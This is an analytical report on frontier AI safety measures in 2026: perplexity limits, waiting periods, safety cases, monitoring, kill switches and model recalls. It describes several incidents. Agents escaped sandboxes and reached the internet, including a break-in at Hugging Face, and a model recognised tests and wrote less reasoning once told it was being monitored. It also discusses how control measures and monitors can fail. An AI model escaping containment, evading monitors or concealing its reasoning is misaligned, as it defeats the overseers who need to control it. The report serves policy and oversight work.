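Pachocki proposed on 22 November that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He worries that AI might help produce a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and he doubts that AI's help with safety research would be enough to keep up.

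OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in an essay on 30 November. According to Infocom's summary, they argue that even a system that follows human intentions could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before their models crossed each limit, starting with evidence that people can still monitor the models. The limits could rise as confidence in the safeguards grew.

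So far the proposal lacks most of what a developer would need to follow it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the plan doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

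### How prediction scores can mislead

Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged. The most serious is that perplexity doesn't capture gains made after pre-training. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, doesn't lower it.

OpenAI's data show how much capability growth a perplexity threshold can miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. If time horizons doubled every 131 days, as METR estimated for the period since 2023, they grew about 200-fold in a thousand days. A threshold set slightly below GPT-4's perplexity could have gone unmet for nearly all of that growth.

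The score has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. A perplexity limit might therefore work better now than it would have in 2024. But if companies agreed to one, each would have a reason to stop just short of it and put its money into reinforcement learning, whose gains the limit wouldn't measure. thezvi also doubts that better prediction alone caused the jump in mathematics, since other parts of training were improving at the same time.

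Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Developers test on different texts, and their tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. For example, two models might have the same total uncertainty of 20 on a 100-byte passage, but one tokenizer splits it into 25 tokens and the other into 20. Log-perplexity is the average uncertainty per token, so the first model scores 0.8 and the second scores 1.0. The second looks much worse even though both predict the passage equally well.

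Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested measuring uncertainty per byte of text, which would remove this problem. Microsoft has already made one direct comparison, because its MAI-2 Base model uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set. The model scored 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Infocom says outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because the test text is OpenAI's private code. Microsoft's result suggests that a trusted outsider could verify them if OpenAI shared the text. If OpenAI shared it widely, though, developers might train on it and make their scores meaningless.

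Even within one company, the scale is uneven. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a score of zero, and nobody knows how low a score can go. If the floor were 0.60, GPT-3.5 would have been 0.39 above it and GPT-4 0.31 above it, a reduction of about a fifth. The same drop of 0.08, from 0.76 to 0.68, would halve the remaining distance. Pachocki expects small improvements in score near the floor to bring larger gains in ability, in which case evenly spaced limits would give less and less protection.

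Perplexity is still a better basis for a limit than compute in one important way, because it reflects efficiency gains made in pre-training. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, noted that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A compute limit does not capture that progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR also called perplexity a natural measure for limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Anthropic had not done so when thezvi wrote, and he thought American securities law might make it hard for the company to publish so soon after selling shares to the public.

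### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a fixed delay that applies to a new frontier model whatever its tests show. Unlike an if-then commitment, it delays the developer even if nobody has found a danger.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive says that pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable" but that companies should slow down (Amodei, 2026). One of his five principles for legislation is "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI builds its own successor without human involvement. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself has adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier". During those two weeks, the company won't use the model for research aimed at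 making later models more capable.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that the proposed law would impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days on models much more capable than earlier ones, and that a qualified agency could extend it. In both versions, staff may use the new model for safety work immediately. The exemption makes sense because the people building safeguards could get more done during the wait with the best tools.

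For dangers that come from the forbidden use, a waiting period of W months can be subtracted from the delays in the timing condition. Safeguards that are ready I + A + S months after the last reassuring test then only have to cover models that existed W months earlier:

R = g × 2^((I + A + S − W)/D)

The table uses the earlier worked example, with a four-month doubling time. The last column assumes that each model helps build the next one as soon as its wait ends.

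| Waiting period | Required ratio R | Warning level for a 40-hour threshold | Most model generations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 10 hours | No limit |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 11 hours | 26 |
| 60 days | 2.7 | 15 hours | 6 |
| 90 days | 2.3 | 17 hours | 4 |

Measuring a time horizon can take two weeks by itself, so a 14-day wait may end before anyone has decided what the result means. A 60-day wait would cover the three weeks that the example allows for testing and a decision, and leave more than five weeks to work on safeguards. If the developer used the wait for neither testing nor safeguards, it would only postpone the danger.

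The table also shows what Amodei means when he calls the rule "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods keep a nuclear reaction from running away. If a model could design and train its successor in a few days, a 60-day wait would still allow no more than six generations a year. Developers don't reach that limit today, because major new models take months to build, but it could matter a great deal if development became fully automatic. The rule doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last.

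The wait doesn't prevent a thief from stealing the weights on the first day, and the rule doesn't cover attacks by customers once the company releases the model. It also wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping in July, since they were taking part in a test of hacking ability.

### Objections to waiting

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, think the proposed waiting periods are too short. They added the wait to a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how AI research might speed up on the way to superintelligence. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

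Amodei had written in September that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it added a year or two. If the delay to superintelligence grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The simulation depends on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, and a wait that delays superintelligence by less than a year could still give evaluators time to test each model. But the simulation is a strong reason not to treat a 60-day wait as a substitute for slowing development.

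Another objection is that outsiders can't check whether a company really waits. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that Anthropic alone draws the line between research on capabilities and exempt work on safety. The same project can often be both. For example, a better way to catch models that cheat during training makes the models safer and the training more effective. The starting date can be unclear too. GLM-5.3 got its gains from about two months of further training on an existing base, and a company could describe a similar update as the same model and not begin a new waiting period.

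Someone inside the company should be able to check the dates fairly easily, because records of computer use would show who ran a model and when. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have access similar to an employee's, in an arrangement like bank supervision. But thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Checking dates should require less secret information than judging a model's abilities, so the access problem may be easier to solve for a waiting period than for a capability threshold.

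A company that waits also loses more ground if its rivals don't. Amodei argues that even six weeks, the minimum delay to Anthropic's next training run, matters when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that a company that holds back gives its rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers with better models. A four-month wait might erase a company's entire lead and still fall far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. That is a good argument for requiring the wait by law, though an American law would not bind developers in China.

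### What someone still has to detect

Compute thresholds and perplexity limits remove the need to detect dangerous capabilities only if crossing them has a fixed consequence. A law that banned all training above 10^26 operations, for example, would not depend on capability tests. Amodei prefers to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and would have an agency set those thresholds. His proposal for pacing the frontier therefore still depends on accurate capability evaluations.

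Under OpenAI's proposal, a limit would apply even if developers had not detected each dangerous capability, but they would have to show that their monitoring worked before crossing it. Whether monitoring works is also hard to test. Rodriguez reports that in safety tests, OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When the testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. A developer could therefore pass the monitoring milestone with a model that behaves differently outside tests. People would also have to set the first limit without knowing which abilities lie just beyond it.

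Waiting periods come closest to working without detection, but only until the wait ends. Then someone must decide whether the model is safe to use, and Business Standard points out that developers share no method for judging whether a model can safely help train its successor. Starting the wait also takes some judgement, because both versions of the rule apply only to models that advance the frontier or are much more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic decides for itself which of its models count.

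A simple alternative would be to start the waiting period whenever a model sets a new record for training compute or perplexity. Such a crude trigger is acceptable here because a false alarm would delay only one kind of use by a few weeks, whereas a false alarm that required security against governments could stop a company's work for years. But GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 and probably would not have set a perplexity record either, so this trigger might have missed it. Starting the waiting period for every new model, including minor updates, would close that gap, but companies would then have to wait many times a year for models that pose no new danger. They would probably respond by releasing fewer updates or asking for exemptions, which someone would have to judge.

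## Which safeguards can be in place before any threshold is found?

A developer can apply some safeguards to every frontier model from the first day of training. It can protect the weights, cut the model off from the internet during training, monitor what the model does, widen access in stages, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. These safeguards don't depend on finding a capability first, so a late or missed finding doesn't delay them. OpenAI has rebuilt much of its research infrastructure along these lines since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

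### What drops out of the timing condition

In the worked example, the required ratio R was 3.8 for a developer that started building safeguards after a warning and 1.9 for one that had built them beforehand. The second developer still needed some warning because it waited for a test before switching the safeguards on. If the safeguards are already running, I, A, S and g drop out of the formula, g because a test that understates the model's capabilities no longer delays them.

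This works only while the safeguard is strong enough for the model. Security that stops criminals may not stop a government, so the developer will eventually need an upgrade, and the timing condition applies to that upgrade. Stronger initial safeguards postpone it. If they are good enough for models that can do 160-hour tasks instead of 40-hour ones, the developer gains two doublings, or eight months if task length doubles every four months.

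The drawback of a standing safeguard is that the developer has to maintain it from the first day, even for models that turn out to be harmless. It therefore makes most sense where one measure covers several dangers.

### Protecting the weights

Weight protection is the safeguard best suited to being in place before any threshold is found. Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including those the tests missed, and can add more with further training and more computing power. The other safeguards also depend on weight protection, because a developer cannot monitor or restrict a stolen copy, just as it cannot monitor or restrict a copy of an open-weight model.

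RAND's Level 3 security, which is meant to stop most criminals and insiders, looks achievable for every frontier model, because Anthropic has aimed its ASL-3 security at similar attackers since May 2025. Level 5 does not look achievable if RAND is right that nobody can currently reach it. A standing rule can require the best security that exists, but some states might still break in. Anthropic is trying to reduce that risk with highly restricted computing clusters that would make its model designs harder to steal, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Even perfect security against theft would not stop customers from misusing a model they are allowed to use.

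### Isolation and monitoring

Isolating a new model protects outsiders before anyone knows what it can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes limit what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter cuts off the whole cluster. The company has also removed shared services that might have had flaws and reduced accounts' permanent access rights. It tests this isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to get out.

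That check is limited because the next model may be better at escaping than the ones that tried. OpenAI concluded from the July break-in that it should not rely on sandboxes alone for highly capable models. In September, after weeks of this hardening, another agent got past its internet restrictions during training, and monitoring caught it.

Monitoring can catch behaviour that nobody tested for. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system OpenAI had built by August. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The system checks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. Because it targets misbehaviour by the model,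 it is less suited to catching an employee who misuses a model that follows instructions.

OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In the worst case, the pause comes about an hour after the concern surfaces. That would have been soon enough in July, but it might be too late to stop a faster attack.

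The response can also fail when detection works. In September the alert reached a person quickly, but the training run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether it should. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

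OpenAI's remedy, announced on 9 November, is a central service called Control Room. Each research job gets an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing any output. A person or a monitoring system can order a job to stop, which cuts off its output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* notes that this last rule covered only frontier research at first, with the rest to follow within days.

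OpenAI's kill switch can stop a run in 35 seconds, but most of the delay in September came before anyone had decided to stop the run. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has released no independent performance results and no figures on how often false alerts have stopped a job. The false-alert rate matters a good deal. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains a real escape and the monitors wrongly flag 1 percent of the others. Staff would then see about 100 false alarms for every real one, and people who see that many tend to become slower to believe the next.

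### Widening access in stages

OpenAI divides a model's development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that once employees use the model for practical work, they can connect it to the internet, to Slack and to the company's code and infrastructure. During internal deployment, the company relies more on alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend, and on controls built into the product. The review before internal deployment has to be good because the model gains access to more systems while its containment is loosened.

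OpenAI and Anthropic have both released some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If the tests missed something, only a few people, all known to the developer, would come across it at first. Toh and Jain would make this a rule that regulators administer. A model not yet shown to be safe would get the narrowest access its tier permits, or move up to a stricter tier until the developer supplies the evidence.

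The small first group in a staged release is unlikely to find rare problems. If one user in 10,000 would discover a dangerous use, the chance that at least one of 100 partners does so is about 1 percent. With 10,000 users it is 63 percent. Vetted partners are also unlikely to try what a criminal would. Staged release works better with several monitored stages than with one short preview before general release. It doesn't suit open weights, because the developer can't return to an earlier stage after publishing them.

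### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who has access similar to an employee's and can independently judge a company's safety practices. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI matched the pledge. Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September recommends similar steps.

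Evaluators of this kind guard against the company's own mistakes and excuses, but they don't contain a model. Outsiders learned about most of the lapses in Anthropic's first policy year only because the company disclosed them, whereas an evaluator working inside the company could have seen them at the time. METR spent weeks inside the company and gave the public a more informative figure for Anthropic's speed-up than the company's own report had.

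thezvi worries about the incomplete access evaluators have had so far, and also that companies can go through audits and third-party tests without anything happening as a result. An evaluator who finds a problem still has to persuade the company to act, unless the law gives somebody the power to stop the work.

### Work stops unless someone argues that it is safe

Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that they are already common in aviation and nuclear power. Under a strict safety-case rule, work stops unless someone makes the argument that it is safe, whereas a trigger lets work continue unless someone finds a danger.

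| What the developer knows | Trigger that needs a finding | Trigger that acts on doubt | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests show a dangerous capability | Adds safeguards or stops | Adds safeguards or stops | Stops unless it can argue that the safeguards are enough |
| Tests are inconclusive | Goes on | Adds safeguards or stops | Stops unless it can argue that the safeguards are enough |
| Nobody tested for the danger | Goes on | Goes on | Stops only if a reviewer notices the gap |

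The companies' "cannot rule out" decisions belong in the third column. In the last row, where nobody thought to test, a safety case can do better than those decisions, but only if a reviewer thinks of the danger.

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September apply this approach to every frontier run of reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* requires safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines leave out internal and external deployment. They cover alignment, containment and monitoring during training. The developer should repair training tasks that reward cheating, log agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, and track whether the model recognises tests, stopping training if set limits are passed. It should also keep its automated graders from seeing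 the model's written reasoning, since a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write whatever scores well.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes who reviews the safety case for a training run. Someone outside the training team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run also answers for the safety case in performance reviews. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run. This last rule also depends on a trigger, but one that is easier to act on because a security hole is more definite than a capability.

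OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case before Control Room would let it run. This makes the safety case hard to skip, but it doesn't ensure that the argument is good, and everyone with a veto works for the company. Under METR's template, a third party would approve the case, which seems better for a company with a product to ship.

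### How far a safety case still rests on capability tests

METR names three kinds of argument that a developer can make before internally using a model capable of automating AI research. These arguments depend on capability tests to different degrees.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Main evidence | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't do the harm | Capability tests, and forecasts from earlier models | Weak elicitation makes the model look weaker than it is |
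| Control | The safeguards would hold if the model tried | Attempts by people and strong models to defeat the safeguards | The new model may be better at it than those that tried |
| Alignment | The model wouldn't try | Its behaviour in tests and training | It may behave differently when it recognises a test |

A safety case based on inability has all the weaknesses of the tests it relies on. METR's template requires developers to make such a case before each increase in training, about a model that doesn't exist yet.

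OpenAI's guidelines rely mainly on control and alignment, so a missed capability weakens the safety argument less, though it still weakens it. If OpenAI's tests had underestimated Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI would have trained the model under looser controls, and a safety case written for those controls would have seemed sound.

The same problem affects the layers of protection that OpenAI calls defence in depth. If three layers each failed independently one time in ten, all three would fail together only one time in a thousand. But a developer that underestimates a model may make all three layers too weak, and a joint failure would then be much more likely than that. A standing safeguard avoids this problem only if the developer designs it for the strongest model it can plausibly imagine, rather than for the latest model's score.

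Rigour is a further difficulty. American nuclear regulators put numbers on a short list of accidents, those that damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, doubted that anyone could do this for AI soon, because the risks are so many and so vaguely understood, and because no dangerous systems existed to study. He thought mature methods could take decades. Delaying AI until then looked unrealistic to him, and he preferred rough commitments that companies publish early and keep improving. (He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

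If he is right, a strict safety-case rule amounts to a ban, at least for a while. OpenAI avoids that by treating full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepting less for now. That is probably the only way to keep training under such a rule, but the rule's protection then depends on how weak an argument the reviewers will accept. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the reviewers have rejected one.

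### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic took a precaution without an announced trigger when it delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said on 30 November that no security incident or specific concern had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay is meant to give Anthropic time to protect the weights and improve alignment. The company has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, with more than 100 to follow, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

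The decision to delay pre-training may not have been entirely independent of triggers. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had reached its threshold for accelerated AI research, and the safeguards due at that point include making its models harder to steal. But Tech Trenches found that the prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a recent decision to delay pre-training for more than a month for the sake of weight security. Anthropic therefore made that decision at least two weeks before it declared the threshold reached, and it may well have expected the finding. Warning levels are meant to prompt this kind of early preparation, but Anthropic seems to have prepared without one.

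A six-week delay would cover about a third of the four-month lead time in the worked example. The delay applies only to a new base model, so Anthropic can keep improving its existing models, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The writer still believes the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

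### The costs, and who can afford them

People who think current models are mostly harmless object that standing safeguards burden every model because of a few dangerous ones. OpenAI says that meeting its new standards has caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research. Monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent, but only to the computing it covers, which is used to run models. If the monitored work made up half of OpenAI's computing, the total would rise by 10 percent. That increase seems reasonable for a company whose agents have twice got out onto the internet.

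Toh and Jain accept part of the objection. They think worry about frontier systems should not restrict models that pose little risk, and their lowest tier, meant for teaching, would have open weights and need no registration. But somebody must decide which models count as frontier. A crude measure such as training compute would be enough, because the developer of a wrongly included model would have to pay for monitoring and security but would not have to halt.

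These costs would be harder for small developers to bear. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that the extra computing will make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. METR's template partly addresses this by having developers well behind the leaders run only cheap public benchmarks. The heavier measures start when a developer's scores approach those of an earlier generation of frontier models or when it trains specifically on chemical or biological data. That doesn't help a company with 30 employees that has caught up with the leaders, but such a company shouldn't be exempt from security merely because it is small, since its weights are worth as much to a thief as anyone else's.

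Safeguards that are always on can also make a company overconfident. Axios reported that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. By the end of November, it was delaying a training run to improve alignment and security. Independent attempts to defeat the safeguards, with published results, would be a better guide to how well they work than either company's confidence.

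The last objection is that careful companies lose ground to careless ones. Amodei puts the American lead over the main Chinese developers at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of it. He replies with what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. OpenAI's quick adoption of embedded evaluators fits this account. thezvi answers that this works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which also pushes its rivals to develop AI faster, and that even the highest standard is still far too low.

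A company can probably keep up standing safeguards alone more easily than a promise to pause. A rival that skips monitoring saves some computing, which is worth much less than the months it would gain while a competitor paused. But the safeguards cover only the models of the companies that run them, so they do nothing about open models such as Z.ai's.

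## What limits the harm when a capability is found too late?

Suppose a developer's tests missed a dangerous ability, its existing safeguards didn't contain it, and users have found it in a released model. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can still restrict how people use the model or switch it off. If other people have copied the weights, the developer can't do either to those copies, and the harm depends on how well everyone else has prepared.

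### Restricting or withdrawing a hosted model

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, adapted the methods that security teams use after a computer break-in. They list five kinds of restriction that a developer can put on a released model, alone or in combination:

| Restriction | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Block some accounts, or admit only approved ones | The developer must know who its users are |
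| On frequency | Allow fewer prompts an hour | Honest heavy users lose out too |
| On features | Filter answers, or stop customers from fine-tuning | Users may find ways around filters |
| On uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off outside tools | The developer must know what customers do with the model |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, or delete it | Products built on the model stop working |

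Milder restrictions are useful because a developer whose only option is to shut a model down will hesitate to do so. In one hypothetical case, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and agent software that used to stall now works well enough for large-scale misuse. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.

A developer can restrict a deployed model quickly only if it has prepared. O'Brien and colleagues want it to decide in advance who may order a restriction and which findings warrant one, arrange substitutes for customers who can't do without the model, and reserve the right to restrict access in its contracts. Where harm could spread fast, some restrictions should start automatically. The developer also shouldn't rely only on its own logs. In both hypothetical incidents, outsiders help reveal the problem,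 journalists in one and Twitter users in the other.

Companies have withdrawn models quickly before. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because its output included fabricated information. Few customers depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more products came to rely on them, especially if less careful rivals could pick up the customers.

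### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The US government forced a much larger withdrawal in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards against hacking, the government ordered Anthropic to immediately block access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. It also suspended Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that it had given to selected partners.

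Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), Anthropic left the model unchanged and added a classifier that recognises the reported technique and passes such requests to an older model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

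The episode confirms that a developer can withdraw a hosted model almost immediately, but also that poor preparation makes the withdrawal broader than necessary. The government had asked Anthropic to restrict some users, but Anthropic couldn't tell them from the rest, so hundreds of millions of people lost access.

In a statement on the order, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak and disagreed that this justified a recall. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, though its later comparison with weaker models supported its view. Still, officials who hear of a possible danger can't wait for two weeks of testing before they act. A short suspension while experts check the evidence seems reasonable, provided somebody can end it quickly if the danger turns out to be small.

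Export controls were also an awkward legal basis for the order, because they govern which foreigners may have a technology. As written, the order would have left the jailbreak available to any American attacker. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

### Reporting duties and the power to recall

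Governments can act on a late discovery only if they hear about it. Several laws and codes now set deadlines, all counted from when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it:

| Rule | Event | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
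| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious security breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines don't shorten the time a developer takes to notice, which was the larger problem in some of the 2026 break-ins. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the leading federal bill, counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A developer that discovers a dangerous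 ability in a released model before anyone has used that ability may also have none of these to report. California's definition is narrower, because theft of weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. Ziosi et al. say California must still make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

Few governments have an explicit power to undo a release. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a developer that doesn't comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar for the United States on 10 June, two days before the order against his company. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI models to aircraft and argues that the government should be able to have a release "blocked or reversed" if a model fails high safety standards.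 Qualified third parties would test for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government's power would cover only those dangers and would need protections against political favouritism. Developers would have to report incidents in those areas promptly.

The power to reverse a release is the part of the proposal that helps after detection has failed, but the proposal is vague about it. Elsewhere, the same essay describes a power to "block or deter" deployment, as does Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A company below both financial thresholds could therefore release a dangerous model without facing the test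 or the recall.

OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in that scheme can't block deployment. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, gives little reason to expect a strong recall power soon, because the toughest state bills have failed while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. A federal draft described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) would at least forbid large developers to retaliate against whistleblowers, who may be officials' only way to learn of a late discovery that a company wants to keep quiet.

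### Weights that nobody can recall

A recall order can't retrieve copies of an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their plan because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

Controlled models can end up in the same position. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request. A leaked model can also help people attack hosted ones. In O'Brien and colleagues' second hypothetical case, people use a leaked model to develop attacks on a stronger model's filters faster than its developer can fix the filters. The developer withdraws the stronger model even from approved customers, because attackers might hack into their accounts.

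Falling costs make the problem worse. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A government trying to keep a given capability from spreading would have to monitor more developers every year.

### Preparing for the capability to spread

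Bernardi and colleagues therefore argue for adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an AI capability that already exists, however widely it has spread. They see it as a complement to limits on the models themselves. Society can make a harmful attempt harder or more expensive (avoidance), make it less likely to succeed (defence), or reduce the damage afterwards (remedy).

Helen Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the best model of the day costs more to train each year, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. An ability that first required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. She calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, because during that time defenders know what attackers will soon be able to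 do.

The table sorts some of the measures that Bernardi and colleagues suggest for cyberattacks and Toner suggests for biology:

| Step | Attack on a power grid | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Better detection of intruders, agreements to prosecute them abroad | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defence | AI-assisted defence, shared warnings | Disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment |
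| Remedy | Spare capacity, repair plans, compensation | Rapid production of vaccines and treatments |

Toner's buffer has to cover both noticing the capability and preparing for it. For hacking, open models have recently been four to seven months behind closed ones. If a developer takes two months to notice what its model can do, defenders have two to five months left to prepare.

Toner suggests that developers can gain time by delaying the wide release of new abilities, and evaluators by forecasting them earlier. Forecasts don't have to identify exactly when a model will cross a threshold. In 2025 she already thought that models which could help novices make known pathogens were clearly coming, and that work on defences should start. Better disease monitoring would have been worth paying for even if she had been a year too early.

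### Hacking: finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders got early access to the strongest hacking models in 2026. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives Mythos 5 to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model. An executive order of 2 June set up a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic agreed to take part.

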